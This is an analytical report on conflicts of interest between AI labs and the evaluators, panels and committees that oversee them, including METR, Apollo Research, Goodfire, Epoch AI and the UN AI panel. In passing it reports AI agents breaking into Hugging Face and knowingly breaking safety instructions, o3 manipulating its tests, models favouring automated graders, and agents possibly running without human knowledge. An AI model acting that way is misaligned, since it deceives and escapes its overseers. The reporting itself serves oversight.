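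If Kolter still has his position at Gray Swan, the two roles could conflict. His committee might have to decide how far to trust a test that Gray Swan ran, or whether OpenAI should buy more testing of the kind Gray Swan sells. Gray Swan's staff might hesitate to report a serious weakness in an OpenAI model when a Gray Swan founder chairs OpenAI's safety committee. An OpenAI competitor that hired Gray Swan might worry about what OpenAI could learn. There is no public evidence that any of this has happened.

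The same background makes him well suited to the committee. In 2023, his team developed automated ways to get past language models' safeguards. A chair who knows how to break a model is less likely to be reassured by a weak test. Without that expertise, the committee might have to take the company's engineers at their word.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published recusal terms for Kolter's work with Gray Swan like those the Foundation published for Christiano. He may well withdraw from decisions about the firm, but outsiders don't know which ones. He could fairly easily stay out of a decision to hire Gray Swan, but staying out of every release decision that relies on its results would be much harder and could leave the committee without its chair when it most needs his expertise.

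OpenAI has removed a more obvious dual role from the committee before. It named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as one of the committee's leaders when it formed the committee in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to review safety decisions he was responsible for as chief executive. He had left the committee by September, seemingly because of concerns about conflicts of interest, according to Fortune (2024). He lost his vote and his say over the agenda, but the company kept some influence over information because its employees know more about its unreleased models than anyone else does.

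### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members assess evidence and don't test models themselves, but they can still judge a particular company. On 21 September 2026, they published an assessment of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents.

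Four days later, *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in the British newspaper Byline Times, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies the panel had assessed. It also said the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN could acknowledge conflicts and still stand by everything the panel wrote, and a shared donor is a less direct tie than a salary.

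Some panel members have more direct ties, which were public from the start. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* reported that the nominees for the three-year terms included Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of a Microsoft research lab. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at a press conference that all members would serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. Google still employs Barral, however, and it might gain if the panel's findings embarrassed OpenAI, or lose if they led to stricter rules for every lab.

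On the day the panel published its assessment, a reporter asked Barral about public warnings that AI could kill everyone. She replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Her answer is weak evidence that her employer, Google, influenced her. Google has a commercial interest in people staying calm about AI, but the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel, also criticised all-or-nothing talk about AI risk at the same event. Her co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called for a "rational discussion" even though he takes catastrophic risks seriously.

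The General Assembly's resolution allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. This stops one company from filling the panel but doesn't exclude company employees. The resolution also doesn't specify how the panel sets its rules of procedure, because governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The UN-backed panels on climate change and biodiversity let their member governments decide such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

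In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the AI panel for naming its donors but not publishing declarations of its members' interests. They said this was "not evidence of capture", but objected that the panel hadn't demonstrated its independence, which readers can't judge without knowing the members' ties.

The panel's choice of topic shows how hard it is to detect influence over an agenda. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, asked why the panel had started with the Hugging Face break-in and why it had treated the incident mainly as a failure of the model. They thought this drew attention away from the company that built and deployed the model. A lab's influence could explain the framing, but so could the views of the panel's co-chair, who has warned for years about losing control of AI. The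 panel also reached two conclusions that are unflattering to OpenAI: basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions.

Multiple roles can raise doubts even when none of them is with a lab. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines Bengio's work for the British government, which chose him to chair the International AI Safety Report. In April 2025, officials announced plans to give a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. The first reason they listed was his role as the report's chair. He also joined the advisory board of a government research programme that funds a project he leads at LawZero, his AI safety nonprofit. Kahl objects that each position could have proper rules without anyone checking the combination of positions.

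This overlap has reasonable explanations. Mila was a natural place to base staff helping Bengio with the report, and a programme may want one of the field's leading scientists as both an adviser and a researcher. But other researchers may hesitate to challenge someone who chairs an official report and advises a programme that could fund them.

### How drug advisers with company ties voted

AI panels rarely publish how individual members voted, so the best evidence on votes comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but makes the final decision itself. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011.

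Pham-Kanter compared members' votes with the financial interests they had reported. She used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with one factor while holding other measured factors constant. In her results, "sponsor" means the company whose drug the committee was considering.

| Member's financial ties | Chance of voting for the sponsor | Odds relative to a member without ties |
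|---|---|---|
| None | About 52 percent | 1 |
| Only to the sponsor | About 63 percent | 1.49 |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | No statistically clear difference from members without ties | 1.16 |
| On an advisory board for the sponsor only | About 84 percent | 4.97 |

Members with ties to several firms seem to have voted much like members without ties, but this finding is less certain than it looks in the table. The reported p-value of 0.48 implies a plausible range of roughly 0.8 to 1.8 for their odds ratio. That range includes the 1.49 for members tied only to the sponsor, so Pham-Kanter couldn't rule out a similar bias in both groups. The advisory-board effect is unlikely to be chance, but its size could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 15.

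The study was observational, so Pham-Kanter couldn't assign ties to members at random. A company may invite doctors onto its advisory board because they already like its drugs. Those doctors might have voted for the drug even without being paid. Alternatively, regular meetings with the company's scientists might have changed their minds. Either explanation would produce the same pattern, and both could be partly true.

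Some kinds of influence also don't show up in votes. If a member with ties persuades colleagues without any, both groups vote more in the sponsor's favor and the difference between them shrinks. In the late 2000s, the FDA reduced one form of deference by having members vote simultaneously, so that nobody could follow earlier votes. Members can still follow a confident colleague in the discussion beforehand.

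Financial ties may change some members' votes without changing a committee's decision. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (2006), by Peter Lurie and colleagues, examined FDA drug committees from 2001 to 2004 and found only a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and members' votes. Excluding everyone with a conflict wouldn't have changed the majority at any meeting studied.

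A February 2005 vote showed that a panel's majority can depend on such members. An FDA panel narrowly supported keeping the painkiller Bextra on the market and letting Vioxx return, even though both drugs increased the risk of heart problems. The New York Times reported that ten of the 32 panel members had recently consulted for the drugs' makers and had voted nine to one for each drug. Without them, the panel would have opposed both. These ten may have known the drugs better or treated more patients who needed them, so the count doesn't prove that money changed the result. The FDA nevertheless asked Bextra's maker to withdraw the drug that April, and Vioxx never returned.

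### Are there enough independent experts?

The main defence of dual roles is that expertise is scarce. Few people know how to train or break the most capable AI models, and labs have employed or consulted many of these people. If a panel excluded everyone with ties to labs, it might lose the people most likely to notice that a test was too easy. Companies also tend to seek advice from leading experts, so a tie may partly reflect competence.

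The FDA has faced a similar shortage. In 2007, Congress limited how often the agency could let experts with conflicts serve on its committees. Critics complained that the limits made it hard to fill seats with qualified people, and Congress removed them in 2012. The change shows that lawmakers took the complaint seriously, but not that unconflicted experts were impossible to find, since an agency may also give up when the search takes too long.

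More than 2,600 people applied for the UN panel's 40 seats, about 65 per seat. Many of them may have known little about how labs train frontier models, but the panel also covers subjects such as public health and child development, where few experts need to have worked at an AI company. A shortage of experts can justify an exception for one expert on one question, but it's a poor reason to ignore ties across a whole panel.

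The argument is also weaker for current employees than for former ones. A panel could exclude people labs now pay and still recruit those who left several years ago. These former employees would know less about the newest models, but the panel could ask current employees to explain those models without letting them help judge the evidence. A longer-term answer is to pay independent researchers well enough that they don't need a lab job to work on advanced models.

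The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers the study panels of a global network of science academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a panel's report even when the panel is fully competent.

### Exclusion, non-voting seats and balanced membership

The EU excludes experts with conflicts of interest from the scientific panel that advises on enforcing its AI Act. Its rules, reproduced by SpringLex (2025), say that the panel's experts should be independent from any AI provider. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, argued that the European Commission couldn't "actively manage" such conflicts instead, because AI companies had spent years building influence in universities and think tanks. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* also supports strict rules because a company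 can legally challenge decisions based on a panel's advice if the panel isn't objectively impartial, as one successfully did in a pharmaceuticals case.

Excluding a conflicted person removes their vote and their chance to persuade colleagues in private. But exclusion works only for ties that the rules cover, so an academic who hopes to join a lab next year may pass every check. Extending the rules to past jobs and shared donors would catch more conflicts but exclude many more qualified people.

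The World Health Organization's cancer research agency, which classifies substances by whether they cause cancer, uses a stricter kind of non-voting participation. It can invite a specialist who has a conflict of interest but whose knowledge the panel needs. The specialist can't chair the meeting, draft the text that interprets the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. An AI panel could use the same arrangement to question a lab's engineers about a model and then decide without them.

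Taking away a person's vote does not take away their influence. The FDA's drug committees include a non-voting industry representative who can join the discussion, which at least makes it clear where industry's view comes from. But a non-voting member who helps write the agenda or controls access to technical information may have more influence than an ordinary voting member. The restriction has to cover drafting and deliberation as well, because colleagues are most likely to defer at those stages.

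Balanced membership keeps people with industry ties on the panel but limits their numbers. Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended at most three such experts in each working group and a separate council for industry. In a group of reasonable size, this limit would prevent them from outvoting everyone else. It would help less if the other members deferred to them on every technical question, so the group would also need independent members who knew enough to disagree.

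Pham-Kanter's results may not justify choosing experts with ties to several AI companies over those with ties to only one. Approving one company's drug can hurt its competitors, so an expert with ties to both the company and a competitor has reasons to support approval and reasons to oppose it. An expert may have similarly opposed incentives when an AI panel compares two labs' models. But competing labs may all want a lenient safety threshold, and an expert who advised three of them would have three reasons to favor leniency.

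## How do investors, donors and business partners tie evaluators to AI companies?

Financial ties involve whole organisations, so an evaluator can't usually remove one by asking a conflicted expert to stay out of a vote. An AI company may pay the evaluator, give it free computing power, own part of it or consider buying it. A donor who owns shares in the company may also fund the evaluator. The pressure a tie creates depends largely on what the evaluator could lose by publishing a critical report.

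### Fees, free computing and joint research

An evaluator that charges fees could lose its next contract if the lab dislikes its findings. Apollo Research turns down work whose pay depends on the result, but no fee policy can make an unhappy lab rehire an evaluator. Evaluators of the most capable AI models have only a handful of possible clients, while an accounting firm can lose a large client and still have hundreds of others.

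Free computing usually creates less dependence than fees do, because it doesn't pay anyone's salary. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, accepts no payment for the assessment it agreed to carry out at OpenAI in late 2026. But OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and temporary workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If OpenAI withdrew this support, Transluce would lose the assessment but could still pay its staff.

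An evaluator has more to lose when a lab gives it free computing between assessments. METR's founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several labs gave METR free model access for research even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them. A lab could end that arrangement after a critical report, and METR would then have to pay the public price or give up some research. Donors can reduce this dependence by paying for computing, though their grants can't buy access to unreleased models. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a $600,000 computing grant from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

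A lab may also be the evaluator's research partner. Apollo and OpenAI have jointly tested training methods meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly working against their developers' intentions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its new assessment at OpenAI as building on this work. The assessment will examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine human control. If the answer is critical, Apollo could lose a research partner, and its own earlier findings might come into doubt. But the joint work has taught Apollo things about OpenAI's training that a newcomer would need months to learn. It has also produced unwelcome results, including evidence that further training can make models prioritize pleasing an automated grader over following users' instructions.

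### Shares and offers to buy

If an AI company owns part of an evaluator, the evaluator could lose its investor's support by publishing a critical report. Scale AI sells training data to AI companies and publishes SEAL, a set of rankings of their models. In June 2025, Meta agreed to invest about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale. Meta's shares carried no voting rights, but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work and kept his seat on Scale's board. Soon afterwards, Google reportedly planned to stop buying data from Scale because it feared that Meta could learn about Google's research.

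A ranking that embarrassed Meta could therefore upset both a large shareholder and an important customer. There appears to be no public evidence that Scale has favoured Meta's models. Other organisations rank many of the same public models, so comparing the rankings would probably reveal a large bias. A small bias, such as choosing a new test that happened to suit Meta, would be harder to detect.

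The prospect of being bought can influence an evaluator. The founders of a small testing firm might earn more from selling it than from all the fees they will ever charge, and a harsh report could put off the buyer. Outsiders rarely know about the conflict because companies usually keep such talks secret. Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* relayed a report that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a respected security auditor that has worked with OpenAI and made security tools for Anthropic's Claude Code. A purchase would give OpenAI useful expertise but leave other labs with one fewer independent firm to hire.

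### Goodfire's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

Goodfire, a San Francisco startup, has links to two competing labs. It works on interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour, and sells tools for it. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four assessors, alongside METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in an April 2025 funding round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) describes this as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire had already received money from the Anthology Fund, which Menlo leads jointly with Anthropic.

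The size of Anthropic's direct investment is less certain. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts it at $1 million, citing The Information. That was 2 percent of the round, which sold only part of Goodfire, so Anthropic's money would have bought well under 2 percent of the company.

Such a small stake wouldn't normally bring control. A Menlo partner, Deedy Das, joined Goodfire's board, and neither company's announcement mentioned a board seat for Anthropic. But Menlo is also a major investor in Anthropic, so one of Goodfire's directors worked for a firm that gains when Anthropic does well. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic received other rights, such as regular access to Goodfire's accounts.

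It's also unclear whether Anthropic still owns its shares. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* doesn't name Anthropic among the investors, and neither does SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), which lists existing and new investors separately. But Anthropic could have sat out the round and kept its shares, or it could be among the unnamed "others" at the end of both lists.

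In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* still called Goodfire "Anthropic-backed". It reported that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

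What the public knows about the offer comes from unnamed sources. IT之家 relays their account that a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other business arrangement. The companies didn't agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly believed the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

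Goodfire's refusal suggests that it doesn't badly need OpenAI's money. But if the reported reason is right, Goodfire expects AI labs to be its customers. If it published a harsh report, it could lose OpenAI's business and make other labs nervous about hiring it. The report could also rule out a higher offer later. Outsiders don't know whether the talks are over for good.

The Anthropic investment might have the opposite effect, since Anthropic could benefit if Goodfire found serious faults in a competitor's models. These incentives don't necessarily cancel out. Goodfire might hesitate to publish bad news about a possible buyer, and OpenAI might hesitate to show its secrets to a company Anthropic had invested in, so the assessment could be shallower and the report milder. There is no public evidence that either worry has affected Goodfire's work.

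Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers but also plans to publish some of them, according to ITPro. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. If it is, Goodfire's ties are fairly ordinary, because OpenAI knows about them and can judge the advice for itself. The ties are more concerning when OpenAI presents Goodfire to the public as an independent assessor, especially on terms that Mother Jones found the vaguest of the four.

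### METR's donors

METR avoids several of these ties. As a nonprofit, it has no shares for a lab to buy. It also bans gifts from lab employees, and METR's *Why donate?* extends the ban to gifts they direct others to make. Under an earlier policy described by Barnes, METR was open to some gifts from employees, but it excluded senior decision-makers and wanted such gifts to make up less than half of its funding.

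As worded, the current rule wouldn't by itself exclude a former employee or an outside investor who still owns shares in a lab.

METR had revenue of $13.6 million in 2024, according to GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*, which draws on METR's tax filing. In October 2024, METR announced that it would receive about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which the conference organisation TED runs to gather large gifts from wealthy donors. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The total, about $15 million, is more than its 2024 revenue.

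METR could lose a donor by publishing a report the donor disliked, but a lab couldn't cut off the donor's money on its own. METR says it relies on a wide range of donors, which helps as long as no single one provides most of its budget. Growth may make it harder to avoid relying on one donor, because a larger organisation has more salaries to pay and few donors can replace a gift of several million dollars. The Audacious Project combines money from many people, so its total doesn't show how much came from investors in AI.

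### How OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public

Epoch AI is also a nonprofit, but OpenAI commissioned it to create the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revision of its paper on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3's record score. This drew wide attention only in January, when an Epoch contractor wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who had supplied problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they hadn't known that OpenAI would have access other labs lacked. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

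Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors earlier. He promised to tell future contributors more clearly who was paying and who could see their work. Epoch also explained publicly which problems OpenAI owned and could see. It did not give OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems, so that it could check the company's scores, and it later withheld some problems in a harder set altogether.

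In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of OpenAI's o3 and reported a score of about 10 percent, far below the 25.2 percent OpenAI had announced. The gap didn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, and OpenAI may have given its model more computing power or used a different selection of problems. But Epoch published a result that was awkward for a paying customer, which could have taken its next commission elsewhere. Many people were watching how Epoch treated OpenAI by then, so the episode is weaker evidence of how Epoch would act in private.

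Commissions like this may not appear in an evaluator's list of donors. Epoch AI lists donations of at least $70,000, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and a $70,000 grant for FrontierMath in March 2025. Judging how much Epoch depends on labs also requires knowing how much labs pay it for work.

### The argument that donors, companies and evaluators form one network

Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who also invested in Anthropic. An older edition of Epoch AI's funding list, *Our Funding*, includes $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, another early Anthropic investor. Both gifts trace back to Anthropic investors, though neither came from an AI company.

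In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman argues that connections like these form a single network. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which finance organisations that call themselves independent evaluators. Staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities have roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI.

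Bak-Coleman was responding to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, which called on labs to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. One of the Forum's twelve members is Guidelight. Its chief executive, Page Hedley, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to effective altruism. Another link is Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

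OpenAI's four assessors have other links to each other. In 2025, Menlo Ventures named Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo Research, as a member of Goodfire's team. OpenAI may therefore be getting fewer than four independent opinions, although an old job or an advisory role doesn't make two evaluators reach the same conclusion.

Evaluators can also have family ties to the labs. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who soon afterwards joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR said that he joined after the investigation had finished, though he could already have been discussing the seat while it was under way. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading labs, which have employed or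 funded many of the people involved.

Bak-Coleman judges independence by a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. He then asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell, where people who had invested in the two companies funded the charities that paid their inspectors. Most people would probably be suspicious. This argument concerns the appearance of independence, and Bak-Coleman says his point is about the structure rather than any individual's intentions.

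His comparisons with tobacco and drugs are less exact. He cites as a warning the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris funded directly. He also cites a 2017 Cochrane review, which found that studies sponsored by drug and medical device makers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. In both cases, companies paid for research that affected their own products. Moskovitz and Tallinn were only two of Anthropic's many investors, and the evaluators they fund mostly test several companies, so any financial interest the two men have in a single report is much weaker.

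When a donor gives through a foundation, the foundation's staff choose the grants, and a lab can't tell them to stop paying METR or Epoch. This protects the evaluator from an angry lab but not necessarily from an angry donor, because the staff know where the foundation's money comes from. An evaluator that gets most of its budget from one foundation might avoid offending the donor without being asked. The protection is stronger when the evaluator has several unrelated donors or when the foundation has already promised several years of funding.

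Bak-Coleman also expects people to point out that some donors have given their shares away. Moskovitz and Tuna reportedly moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025. They no longer gain personally if the stake rises in value, but the nonprofit does, and it will have less to give away if the value falls. Selling the shares would end this financial interest, as long as the donors didn't put the proceeds into another AI company. The same applies to former lab employees who have sold their shares, although they may still have friends at the lab.

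Bak-Coleman's map shows that many people and organisations are connected, but not which connections are strong enough to influence a report. A grant that pays most of an evaluator's salaries deserves more attention than a job somebody held five years ago. He says the map isn't exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to produce it, and he asks readers to report errors. Defenders of the evaluators told Curi that AI research has always been a small field and that people from the labs are well suited to testing models. If they are right, a similar map would probably connect almost any competent group of testers to the labs.

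### Do critical reports show that evaluators are unbiased?

The best evidence in the evaluators' favor is that they publish bad news about the companies they depend on. In 2025, METR complained about how little time it had to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and reported that o3 tended to manipulate its tests, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. METR said in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and the motive to start running on their own without human knowledge. All four companies had given METR access to their internal models.

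FAR.AI, another nonprofit, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests to do so. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, says Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on such topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge was recommending a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise the success.

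These reports make it hard to believe that labs or their investors can simply suppress criticism. But readers see only what evaluators publish, so an evaluator could report one serious problem and leave out another. METR has acknowledged dropping some weaker unflattering claims.

Critical reports count against the idea that donors with shares in labs buy gentle treatment for them. But even a long record of alarming reports won't reassure someone who thinks that evaluators exaggerate the danger to please their donors. Many of these donors give money because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they may welcome alarming findings even about a company they own shares in.

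Researchers could look for bias in either direction by comparing how evaluators with different funders judge the same model. They could also check whether evaluators whose donors own shares in Anthropic judge its models more leniently than OpenAI's. No one seems to have published such a comparison. Labs often give an unreleased model to only a few evaluators, who may run different tests for different lengths of time, so it would be hard to separate the effects of funding from those of methods.

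## Are disclosure and recusal enough?

Evaluators manage their ties to AI companies mainly by disclosing them and keeping conflicted people out of some decisions. Both methods are easy to adopt because they don't change the rest of the arrangement, in which the company chooses its tester and the tester needs the company's cooperation. The main shared rules are in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard.

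### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 comes with a checklist about how the evaluator ran the assessment. Some of its independence rules forbid certain arrangements, while others require only that the evaluator disclose them.

The clearest prohibition is on control. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes section 2.2, under which the company whose system is being tested must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". A lab therefore can't test its model through a subsidiary and call the result independent. An ordinary contract presumably doesn't count as control, though one that supplied most of an evaluator's income might come close.

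Payment tied to the findings also counts as a threat to independence. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), the AI Evaluator Forum says that evaluators who work inside labs shouldn't accept any payment or other reward that depends on what they find. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but evaluators may still hope that a clean report will lead to more work.

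AEF-1 handles conflicts from shares and jobs mostly through disclosure. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. The evaluator must disclose any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in it, and must say whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the tested company or a direct competitor. Read literally, the standard would let an evaluator use such staff and still comply, as long as it told readers.

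### METR's and Transluce's own policies

METR's policy is broader than the checklist. METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. Its test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less. That could cover a close friendship, a job interview or anything else that the writers of a checklist didn't foresee.

But METR has to apply the test to itself. Its staff know their colleagues and may be confident that a friendship or job offer wouldn't sway them. An outsider can't share that confidence, so METR has to imagine how the conflict would look to someone more suspicious of its staff than it is. The word "materially" also leaves room for judgment.

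METR takes tokens from labs but no fees. Its *Featured Research* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have supplied tokens and access. Apollo Research charges for its work and argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as evaluators in larger, established industries do. An outsider could reasonably worry about either arrangement, so disclosure matters to both organisations.

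Transluce has its own independence and transparency policy. It also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*, so it helps lead the body that sets the standard for its own independence. Evaluators probably know best which pressures labs put on them, but the Forum, like any trade association, may prefer rules that its members can already meet.

### A job offer from Anthropic

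METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how these rules work when a conflict arises. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress was accelerating and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

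METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Depending on how METR analysed it, the index gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. An analyst who leaned slightly towards one answer could have shifted these numbers without making a mistake a colleague would notice.

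METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers couldn't redo the analysis and had to trust METR's judgment, so a conflict of interest on the team mattered more than it would have in a report whose data anyone could download.

One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and said that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed the member's work. But as Bak-Coleman points out, METR answered "No" to the AEF-1 checklist's question about simultaneous employment. The answer was correct, because a job offer isn't employment, but anyone who read only that answer wouldn't have learned about the offer.

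Declining the offer meant the team member wouldn't earn that salary, but it couldn't undo any influence the talks had while they lasted. The colleague's review was a sensible precaution because a reviewer can catch a weak inference or a convenient choice of data, though a reviewer is less likely to notice an interview question that nobody asked.

American accountants' professional code is stricter. An auditor who is considering a job with a client must tell the audit firm and stop working on that client's audit until the job is no longer a possibility. US law similarly bars federal officials from working on matters that affect the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Such a rule could disrupt METR's work, because its team is so small that losing one person halfway through an evaluation would seriously weaken it.

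It is also unclear which result would have pleased Anthropic. The company was preparing to go public later that month, in what could be the biggest share offering ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Investors might have welcomed evidence that its research was speeding up, but regulators might have treated it as a reason to intervene. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A reader who wants to correct METR's estimate for any bias from the job offer therefore doesn't know whether to raise or lower it.

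In a second report that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. A team anxious to please Anthropic would probably not have published that doubt.

### Gaps in the AEF-1 checklist

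Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 misses ordinary conflicts of interest. He imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. While he is assessing the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this.

He may be right about the questions, but section 2.4 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. The job offer and the sister's shares are plainly relevant, so an evaluator who did not disclose them would break the standard. But a general duty lets the evaluator decide what is relevant, whereas an evaluator who is asked a specific question has to give an answer that somebody else may later prove false.

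Recent employment is probably the easiest gap to fix. Bak-Coleman notes that a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR received credit on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI and other labs. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to its safety documentation for GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of that model. Neither case is evidence that the past work changed the findings.

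Scientific journals would normally expect authors to declare such work. PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Many medical journals use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which covers most relationships from the previous 36 months but sets no time limit for money that supported the study itself.

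Any look-back period is somewhat arbitrary. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, so neither rule would have required him to declare that job in late 2026, although he would have had to declare his new seat on the Foundation's board. Because the field is so young, a look-back of three or four years would still cover many moves between labs and evaluators.

A question about job offers would be nearly as simple to add, though the Forum would have to decide when an informal chat becomes a negotiation. Labs probably approach good evaluators often, and if every friendly message counted, the disclosures would become so long that readers might overlook the serious approaches. A written offer or a formal interview would be a clearer threshold.

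The rule against control applies only to the company whose system the evaluator is testing, so OpenAI could control an organisation that assesses Anthropic without breaking section 2.2. The evaluator would have to disclose any shares that OpenAI held in it. Bak-Coleman's example is Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, but he acknowledges that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

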